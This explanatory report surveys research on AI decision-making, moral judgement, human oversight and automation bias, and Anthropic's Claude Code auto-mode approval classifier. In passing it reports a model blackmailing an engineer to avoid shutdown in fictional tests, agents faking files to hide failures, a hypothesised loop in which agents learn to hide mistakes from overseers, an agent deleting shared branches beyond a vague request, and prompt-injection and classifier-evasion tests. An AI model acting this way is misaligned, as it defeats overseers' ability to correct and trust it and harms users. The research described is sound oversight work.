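GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, and the judges gave it 52% of the time. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard had only one right answer, so the gap may not mean that GPT-5 decided better. The standard lists several factors, and a judge could reasonably give more weight to the place of the crash. The judges also applied the cap less often than the designers' reading required (31% of cases instead of 46%), and they avoided it more under the standard than under the rule. They may have used the freedom that the standard gave them, as GPT-5 never did, because they thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her losses.

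So GPT-5 could apply a standard, but it applied this one as if it were a rule. *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, argues that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because they can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. The paper proposes limiting AI judges to cases where the law can be applied mechanically and society agrees that it should be. Someone who distrusts judges' sense of justice could draw the opposite conclusion from the same results.

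Models also differ from one another. GPT-4.1, an older model, always followed the standard and never the rule, apparently because it favoured the state where the parties lived regardless of what the law required. A bank that replaced one language model with another could therefore change how it treats applicants without changing its written policy.

### How models' moral judgements compare with people's

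Applying a standard sometimes requires a moral judgement, and recent studies differ on how good models are at making them. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), critics have overstated the models' failings. When leading models wrote marking guides for analysing moral cases, the guides included 83–89% of the considerations in guides written by people. This is impressive, but a model could list every argument on each side of a trade-off and still have no basis for deciding how much weight to give each side.

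Models' verdicts often match people's too. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the best open model agreed with the majority of human annotators 86% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed among themselves (88%). But the models and the people differed in the moral grounds they selected for their verdicts. The applicant at the bank will want to know the grounds for the decision, and those grounds also affect what the model will decide in the next case.

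A model's agreement with people on ordinary cases may not predict its agreement with them on unusual ones. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and added details known to influence people. Both people and models became more willing to break the rule. People's answers changed most when the person in need was a relative or someone else close to them. For most models, the largest change came when the text spelled out the good consequences. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemma did not necessarily change its answer in the same cases. The human sample was small, with 132 people and 20 scenarios.

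Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem for a bank. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models judged who was at fault, then judged edited versions of the same disputes. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about the same rate as when the models judged an unedited dispute again. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the developer's standing instructions altered 22.5%, although the dispute was unchanged.

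A bank's software could give one answer to an applicant who describes her own missed payments and a different answer to one whose adviser describes the same facts in the third person. People who know how to present a case already have an advantage with human officers, but software could extend that advantage to every decision.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models with pairs of opposite statements. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford an operation that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree that he should rob it, and separately that he should not. Across 14 dilemmas, four small models appeared to support the proposed action 24% of the time with the "should" wording and 77% with "should not". For US commercial models, the figures were 25% and 34%. These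 numbers overstate the problem, because the test counted disagreement with "should not" as support. People who read a sample of the responses counted as support found that 38% did not endorse the action.

Most of these models were from 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. Extra reasoning has had mixed results. It reduced the effect of wording by more than half in one model that Elkins and Chun tested, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that reasoning models still changed about a fifth of their verdicts when the format changed. People are also sensitive to how a question is framed. Neither study tested people on the reworded dilemmas, so the studies don't show that a loan officer would do better.

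A bank could partly remedy this by putting each difficult case to the model fifteen times and sending those with divided answers to a person. In the Reddit study, rewording was most likely to change a model's verdict on the disputes where the model gave varied answers to the same question.

Even good answers may not reflect moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The model's own explanation may not help. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), some models gave sophisticated moral justifications that did not match their choices.

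### Teaching a model reasons

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that training models on reasons makes a large difference, which would be unexpected if they only copied approved answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, it took the unethical option in an average of 22% of runs.

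The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, which reduced the rate at which it gave in only to 15%. When the examples also had the AI explain the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI faced no temptation and only advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader assessment of behaviour than models trained on examples that imitated the test.

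This is direct evidence against the claim that software can only handle cases its makers foresaw. However, the researchers say they cannot rule out situations in which the model would still do serious harm, and they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

The result also has limited relevance to the choice between A and B. The researchers could count failures because almost everyone agrees that an AI should not blackmail engineers, but there is no such agreement about w. The training examples also followed Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. A model trained this way may extend Anthropic's values sensibly to new cases, but Anthropic still chose those values. If the bank asked Claude to choose between A and B, the bank would partly be replacing its own committee's view of fairness with Anthropic's.

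### Who may decide

Suppose a language model chose B over A, and everyone who studied the choice agreed with it. B would still refuse some good borrowers whom A would have approved. One of them could accept that the choice was sensible and still ask what gave a program, or the company that trained it, the right to make a decision that hurt her. According to the argument from legitimacy, a good decision can lack authority if the people it affects cannot contest it. Green warns that people often receive no notice of automated decisions about them and have no real chance to inspect or challenge those decisions.

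If the bank has her income wrong, a program could probably check her payslips and correct the record, though Manchanda and colleagues want people to remain available for such cases because errors in official data are common. But she might accept every fact in her file and object to the rate w, in which case correcting her record would not help. She would need a body that can change the rate, and some way to put pressure on it. Posner and Saran similarly doubt that voters would accept a machine judge that they could not influence through appointments.

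People often delegate ethical choices. They let engineers decide how much risk a bridge may carry, and they accept pensions calculated by formula. People can reasonably delegate a choice to a formula if they can find out who adopted it and get it changed. The Kansas cap on injury damages was a formula that fixed in advance how far an injured person's claim would yield to other interests. People knew the cap was state law and could challenge it in court, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck it down in 2019. Harris County once set bail from a fixed schedule, which kept many poor defendants in jail because they could not pay, until a legal settlement replaced it. When an engineer copies a threshold from a template, the people it affects can't find out who chose it or get it changed.

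A better reply from defenders of software is that human judgement is inconsistent. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar bail cases, individual magistrates made the same decision 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. Some of the disagreement may reflect details that came up only at the hearing, but a difference that large looks more like two policies on young defendants, neither of which anyone had approved. In effect, each magistrate has a private rate for the trade-off. A rate written into a program is easier to find, criticise and change, so on this point software could make decisions more open to challenge than they are now.

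Consistency also has a drawback. If most banks relied on the same language model, one view of fairness would govern lending across the country, and an applicant refused by one bank would have little reason to try another. *Judge AI* points out that human judges vary partly because they hold different philosophies, so removing the variation would also remove some legitimate disagreement.

Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but he agrees with Binns that decisions involving ethical and contextual analysis need human judgement. Under the argument from legitimacy, whoever chooses between A and B must have the standing to set w, and must set it openly and reconsider it when people object. The bank's credit committee only partly meets this requirement, because applicants did not choose its members and cannot remove them. Some of the authority has to come from outside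 the bank, through legislation or a regulator, much as Green would require public approval for algorithms in government. Software could show any of these bodies which applicants would be approved or refused at each value of w before they decide.

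## How well people catch the errors of AI systems

Even when a credit committee sets careful limits, a loan officer may be the only person who sees a particular recommendation before it affects an applicant. Lawmakers often rely on such reviewers. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. Researchers can test whether people can provide this oversight by giving them AI advice that is sometimes bad and recording what they do with it.

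### An experiment with lenders and recruiters

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran such a test with people who work in lending and hiring (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also borrowed 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers, unlike a bank, therefore knew the outcome for every applicant.

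The researchers used these outcomes to train AI models that graded applicants. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" AI used all of these except gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third decided without AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades, and a third saw grades from the generic AI, which strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

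The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Despite the warning, they did not rate the generic AI as less fair than the fair one.

Lenders lost points by overruling the AI. For every 100 points they lent, lenders without AI got back 109. Those with the generic AI got back 110, but would have got 120 by always following its advice. Those with the fair AI, which left out gender and nationality, got back 107 and could have had 115. If lenders had always followed the advice, leaving out gender and nationality would have cost them about 5 points per 100 lent, which is less than they lost by overruling either version.

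Even this weak influence affected who got the loans and jobs. Without AI, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. That preference for women disappeared with the fair AI, but German professionals still favoured Germans over Italians. The generic AI moved choices towards Germans and men, though it is less clear how far it moved them towards men. In their 2024 paper on the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues say that the preference for women turned into discrimination against women. The detailed results in the 2025 report show this reversal among male professionals, and the report describes the AI's gender grades as only marginally influential. Both publications report that human review did not stop the AI's bias against Italians.

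The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. A reviewer who thinks like this has much less reason to correct errors that only hurt applicants than errors that cost the bank money. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

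The set-up was artificial. Adding numbers is not much like a job, and the professionals had only the same six facts as the generic AI, so they couldn't use anything they might have learned by talking to an applicant. The researchers also didn't test the models on a separate group of applicants, which may make the AI look better than it was.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people follow racially biased AI recommendations in hiring. The 528 participants read five résumés and chose three candidates to interview. They chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or one that favoured neither group. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The advice sometimes swayed even people who thought it was poor.

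The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Wilson and colleagues had matched the résumés for quality, so participants had little other basis for choosing and lost nothing by agreeing with the AI. The lenders and recruiters had stated their own preferences among applicants beforehand, and most had years of experience choosing people. But neither group was good at judging when to follow the AI, a skill that human oversight depends on.

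### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into two kinds of error. A commission error means following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a loan officer approves a recommended loan although the file shows that the applicant has just lost his job. An omission error means failing to act because the system did not prompt it, as when the officer never opens the file because the AI didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject correct advice. Gaudeul and colleagues think it describes the professionals they studied better than automation bias does.

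*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found striking evidence of automation bias. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

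Experience helped, but even the experts got most of these cases wrong. The figures may not carry over to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and the researchers chose how often it failed. Still, they show that human review can look reliable while the AI is right and fail when the AI is wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without advice.

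Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI that is better than they are. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Later research has been somewhat more encouraging. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the benefits may be larger when physicians receive training in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative way of working.

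To find out which error does more damage, researchers need to know what a person thought before seeing the AI's answer. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven medical studies that recorded this. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and gave a final answer. The last two columns below come from the paper's counts of how often clinicians changed their minds.

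| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
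| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

Clinicians using AI did better than both the AI alone and clinicians alone in three of the seven studies. To beat the AI, they have to correct more wrong answers than they overrule right ones. With the knee scans, they corrected 203 wrong answers but overruled 249 right ones, so the hospital would have done better to use the AI's diagnoses.

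In the four studies where the AI did best alone, clinicians lost accuracy mostly by sticking to wrong diagnoses when the AI was right, according to counts by Campagner and colleagues. When the AI was wrong, clinicians usually stood by a correct diagnosis. These counts point to a different problem from the "dominance trap" the researchers suggest, in which a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it.

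This seems to conflict with the mammogram study, but much of the difference may come from when people saw the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. Asking clinicians for a diagnosis first protects against automation bias, but it may also make them too attached to their first answer. The colorectal study suggests this risk matters. Its clinicians gave in to wrong advice more often than any others in the table, but they still scored higher than the AI and higher than they did unaided, because they also accepted most of the good advice.

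### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together on many kinds of tasks. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary). On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

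The average combines gains and losses. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI alone was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's by 0.54.

In two tasks from one set of experiments, people made the final decision with help from an AI that was 73% accurate. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the AI scored by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

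These averages support Green's doubts about asking staff to check a model that predicts better than they do. If a bank has such a model, requiring a loan officer's approval will tend to make decisions less accurate. But the averages don't measure how much harm each error does, so the officer's review may still be worthwhile if it catches a few very harmful mistakes.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the results from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss from combining people and AI, a trend that looked hopeful at the time. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely new studies, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse by 0.35 than whichever of the person or the AI did better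 alone.

The newer analysis also has weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The results also varied widely, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular use. But the analysis reproduces the main finding of the earlier, conventional one, and it also found that people and AI did better when they divided the work between them. This second finding is a correlation that experiments would have to confirm, but it might mean that a bank should let the AI assess income and debts while an officer verifies documents, rather than have both judge the whole application.

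Some studies find that people can improve the results of an AI that outperforms them. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for today's models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone. It attributes this to doctors and AI making different mistakes, which cancel each other out.

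A loan officer catches more of an AI's errors when her own mistakes are unrelated to them. Suppose a bank's AI lets through 10% of bad loans, an officer working alone lets through 20%, and either can block a loan. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2% of bad loans get past both. But if the AI's approval makes her less careful, so that she lets through 80% of the bad loans it has approved, 8% get past both, which is only slightly better than the 10% that get past the AI alone.

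When either the AI or the officer can block a loan, the bank also refuses more good applicants. If the AI wrongly blocks 5% of them and the officer, independently, wrongly blocks 10%, the bank refuses 14.5%. A bank that counted only the bad loans its officer caught would miss these wrongful refusals.

### Knowledge that the AI lacks

People are most likely to make different mistakes from an AI when they have information it lacks. Campagner and colleagues call these "broken leg" cases, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may correctly predict from a man's habits that he goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning can make a better prediction.

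In lending, an analyst could prevent an unjustified refusal by knowing facts that a credit-scoring system might overlook. HIIG, a German research institute that studies the internet and society, gives the examples of property that could secure a loan and income that has changed suddenly because the applicant is receiving parental benefits.

Documented cases in which such knowledge stopped a harm are harder to find. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who overrode many of their tool's errors, are probably the best example so far. The bail magistrates in Harris County also used details missing from the database, but nobody has shown that this improved their decisions. Experiments usually can't measure this advantage, because researchers give people and the AI the same information to make the comparison fair. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is one of these, so it is weak evidence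 about an officer who has just spent half an hour with an applicant.

People sometimes know things about a case that the AI doesn't, but that advantage will shrink if banks give the AI the same information. Knowing more also doesn't guarantee better decisions, because people can treat every case as an exception. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre may have done this. They believed they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances, but in the experiment they did no better than chance.

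### How overseeing AI can wear down the overseer

Nearly all these studies lasted a few hours at most, but people oversee AI systems for years. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening, so they are least prepared to step in when they are most needed. At the bank, an officer who once assessed twenty applications a day might now see only the three that are too difficult for the AI, and she no longer has the other seventeen to practise on.

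Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse, summing up their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. Judging the steps properly would require tracking the agent's plans, tool use and exchanges with other programs, so users take shortcuts. Experienced software developers, for example, have assumed that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

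These shortcuts save effort, but they remove the practice that keeps a person's judgement sharp. Beginners may be worse off, because someone who has always used an agent for a task may never learn it well enough to notice mistakes. In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many of the AI's errors as inexperienced ones. This suggests a hospital that lets its radiologists' expertise decline will lose much of its protection against such errors.

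Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions and may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well. A tired overseer approves plans that are confident and easy to skim, so training could produce more such plans, which are harder to examine critically. An agent might even learn which kinds of failure people tend to miss and hide its mistakes among them.

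The evidence for these steps is uneven. The claim that operators lose skills and awareness when they stop doing a task draws on decades of research in fields such as aviation. There is much less evidence that this happens to people who oversee AI agents. Some of it consists of developers' accounts of boredom and inattention, and people who find the work tedious may be more likely to write about it. One study measured weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and writing an essay is different from supervising an agent. Researchers have seen agents conceal failures, for example by making up files, but the full feedback loop, in which worn-out overseers gradually train agents to be harder to oversee, remains a hypothesis. The large comparisons of people and AI cannot settle the matter either,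 since Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not cover long-term effects on skills.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a person using a search engine only has to evaluate results, while a person using an agent has to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, which is much more demanding. They also expect agents to change too quickly for people to catch up. These are good reasons not to rely on adaptation, but they don't show that it will fail. A bank could test this by regularly planting bad offers among its officers' cases and seeing whether the officers got better at catching them.

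Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem. But they reply that people rarely study explanations closely and, as Green also warns, may trust a wrong answer more because of them. Better software also can't help an officer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the task. The research on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but in the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. This partly supports better tools, but doesn't show that people with explanations do better than the AI alone.

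The most far-reaching objection is that alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. They also point out that a common alignment method trains models on the outputs people prefer, which are often fluent, agreeable answers that make people less sceptical. If so, a high approval rate could mean that an agent has become more trustworthy or that its overseers have stopped checking, and developers would need an independent measure of errors to tell which.

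## What happens when an automated check replaces a human approver

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer, originally asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved nearly every request, and Anthropic had to find out whether they were really checking them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an automated approver that uses an AI classifier to make most of these decisions. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans and published a test in which the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, with a few exceptions.

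### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file, run without review, as do some routine changes. A classifier checks all other actions before they run.

The classifier has to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It starts from more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security or interfering with other people's work. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

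The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. This prevents the agent from talking it into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. The classifier also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions, so if the agent tries to cancel a job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

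A quick filter first flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage then reasons about what the filter flagged. Anthropic measured both on real and artificial actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 by Anthropic staff) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

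The slower stage avoids about 810 interruptions in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it lets through more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic made that trade-off for its customers, much as a vendor can decide a bank's fairness policy by setting a default threshold.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person to approve each action, or stops if nobody is there to ask.

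People also set limits in advance. They can list the services the classifier should trust and add actions it must never allow. By default, it blocks the agent from sending code or secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

### The August 2026 comparison

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands. Gartner's case for guardian agents lacks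 this kind of evidence.

Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than this kind of human review caught alone, but only 0.6 points more than the classifier did.

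People blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They blocked 13.6% of the commands overall, so they would be expected to block about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too, which makes people a weaker backup than their overall rate suggests.

The total of 943 is an estimate, because no tester worked alongside the classifier. A developer who knew that software was also checking might pay less attention because of automation bias, or more attention because far fewer prompts would reach her.

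Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Approval fatigue explains only part of the testers' failure, since they approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. On these figures, an organisation that only reduced the number of prompts could expect to bring its reviewers back to about 17%, and would have to change something else about the task to do much better.

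### What a developer knows about her own project

The testers lacked some of the advantages a developer normally has. A developer usually knows which database holds custom 
records and which is a scratch copy, and she has to deal with the consequences if the agent deletes the wrong one. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so their results are good evidence about people who click through prompts for unfamiliar work, but weaker evidence about an engineer protecting a system she built.

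The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's real mistakes were often about consent. It missed about nine of the 52 real cases (17%), and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of those changes. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

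When an instruction is ambiguous, the user can settle it by answering one question, because she knows what she meant. If a bank's loan officer told an agent to "sort out" an application, the software might recognise that sending an offer is a serious step and still misjudge whether she wanted it sent.

Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully. There are probably few such people. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Users' settings are stronger evidence that many don't check every action. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and as of June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking. For many of these users, auto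 mode adds a check where they had removed one.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This supports moving human review to the planning stage, since users can more easily compare a plan with what they wanted. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds. The rejection rate is therefore evidence that users engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

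Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This evidence is useful because it concerns people's own work, but it is weaker than the controlled test. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate of serious harm there would look lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

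The August comparison gave no false-alarm rate for either people or the classifier. A program that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands but been useless. The earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4% makes it unlikely that the classifier succeeded by blocking too much, although that rate comes from Anthropic's own staff and an earlier version. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions.

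Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice may be consistent with the August result if the reviewer knows the system and has time to study a small number of changes. But the test did not examine that kind of review, so it provides no estimate of how much it reduces risk.

### Tests by other organisations

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, was one of two outside groups that tested auto mode for Anthropic. It added artificial attacks to records of real coding work. Anthropic improved the classifier after seeing some of the attacks, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Of the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it also made new mistakes, missing about 2% of those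 the old version had caught.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, so the test provides little evidence for the classifier.

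In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), found much higher miss rates on harder tasks. It tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the classifier because auto mode treated them as routine. Among the other 160, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions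 and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues say that their figures reflect a very different workload and do not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has also improved the classifier since then. Still, the result fits Anthropic's finding that consent is the difficult part. It also shows that a single miss rate reveals little, since the same product missed 17% of dangerous actions on one set of cases and 81% on another.

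*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports a broader comparison, using 682 programming tasks in which an agent could do a specific kind of harm while carrying out a legitimate request. The agent did harm in 19.7% of the tasks with no approver and in 14.8% with auto mode. But auto mode also reduced the share of tasks completed safely, from 57.4% to 44.0%.

In a second set of 102 tasks, the harm was not visible in the text of the command. The agent did harm in 71.6% of these tasks with no approver and 62.7% with auto mode, a difference that could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a model from another company as the agent, so they did not test the version that Anthropic's customers use.

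They also built their own approver, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. An AI model then receives a report of what changed and decides whether to keep or undo the changes. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier, harm on the second set fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, with the same agent and approver models.

Each harmful task in this set had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without the report, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With it, the approver blocked 1.0%, and harm also fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. A stricter approver would not have achieved this, because it could not tell the twins apart without the report. A loan officer asked to approve "send the offer" without seeing the offer would have the same problem.

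Better information did not fully make up for a weaker model. When Wu and colleagues gave the report to a less capable approver, the approver blocked far fewer harmless twins, but the harm rate did not improve. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the second set of tasks, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The work of Ji and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues gives reasons to doubt that auto mode catches 89% of dangerous actions in general. But neither group tested human approvers, so their work gives no reason to think people would do better on the same tasks.

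### Who checks the classifier

An automated approver could fail in ways that another AI model would not notice. At launch, auto mode used one of Anthropic's Claude models to check the actions of Claude agents. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes. They may also show self-preference, which means judging their own work, or that of a related model, too favourably. Both problems could also affect Anthropic's study of flagged sessions, because a model graded the harm.

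A second automated approver helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. A company would have to test both on the same commands to find out how much their mistakes differ, because their separate miss rates would not show whether they miss the same ones.

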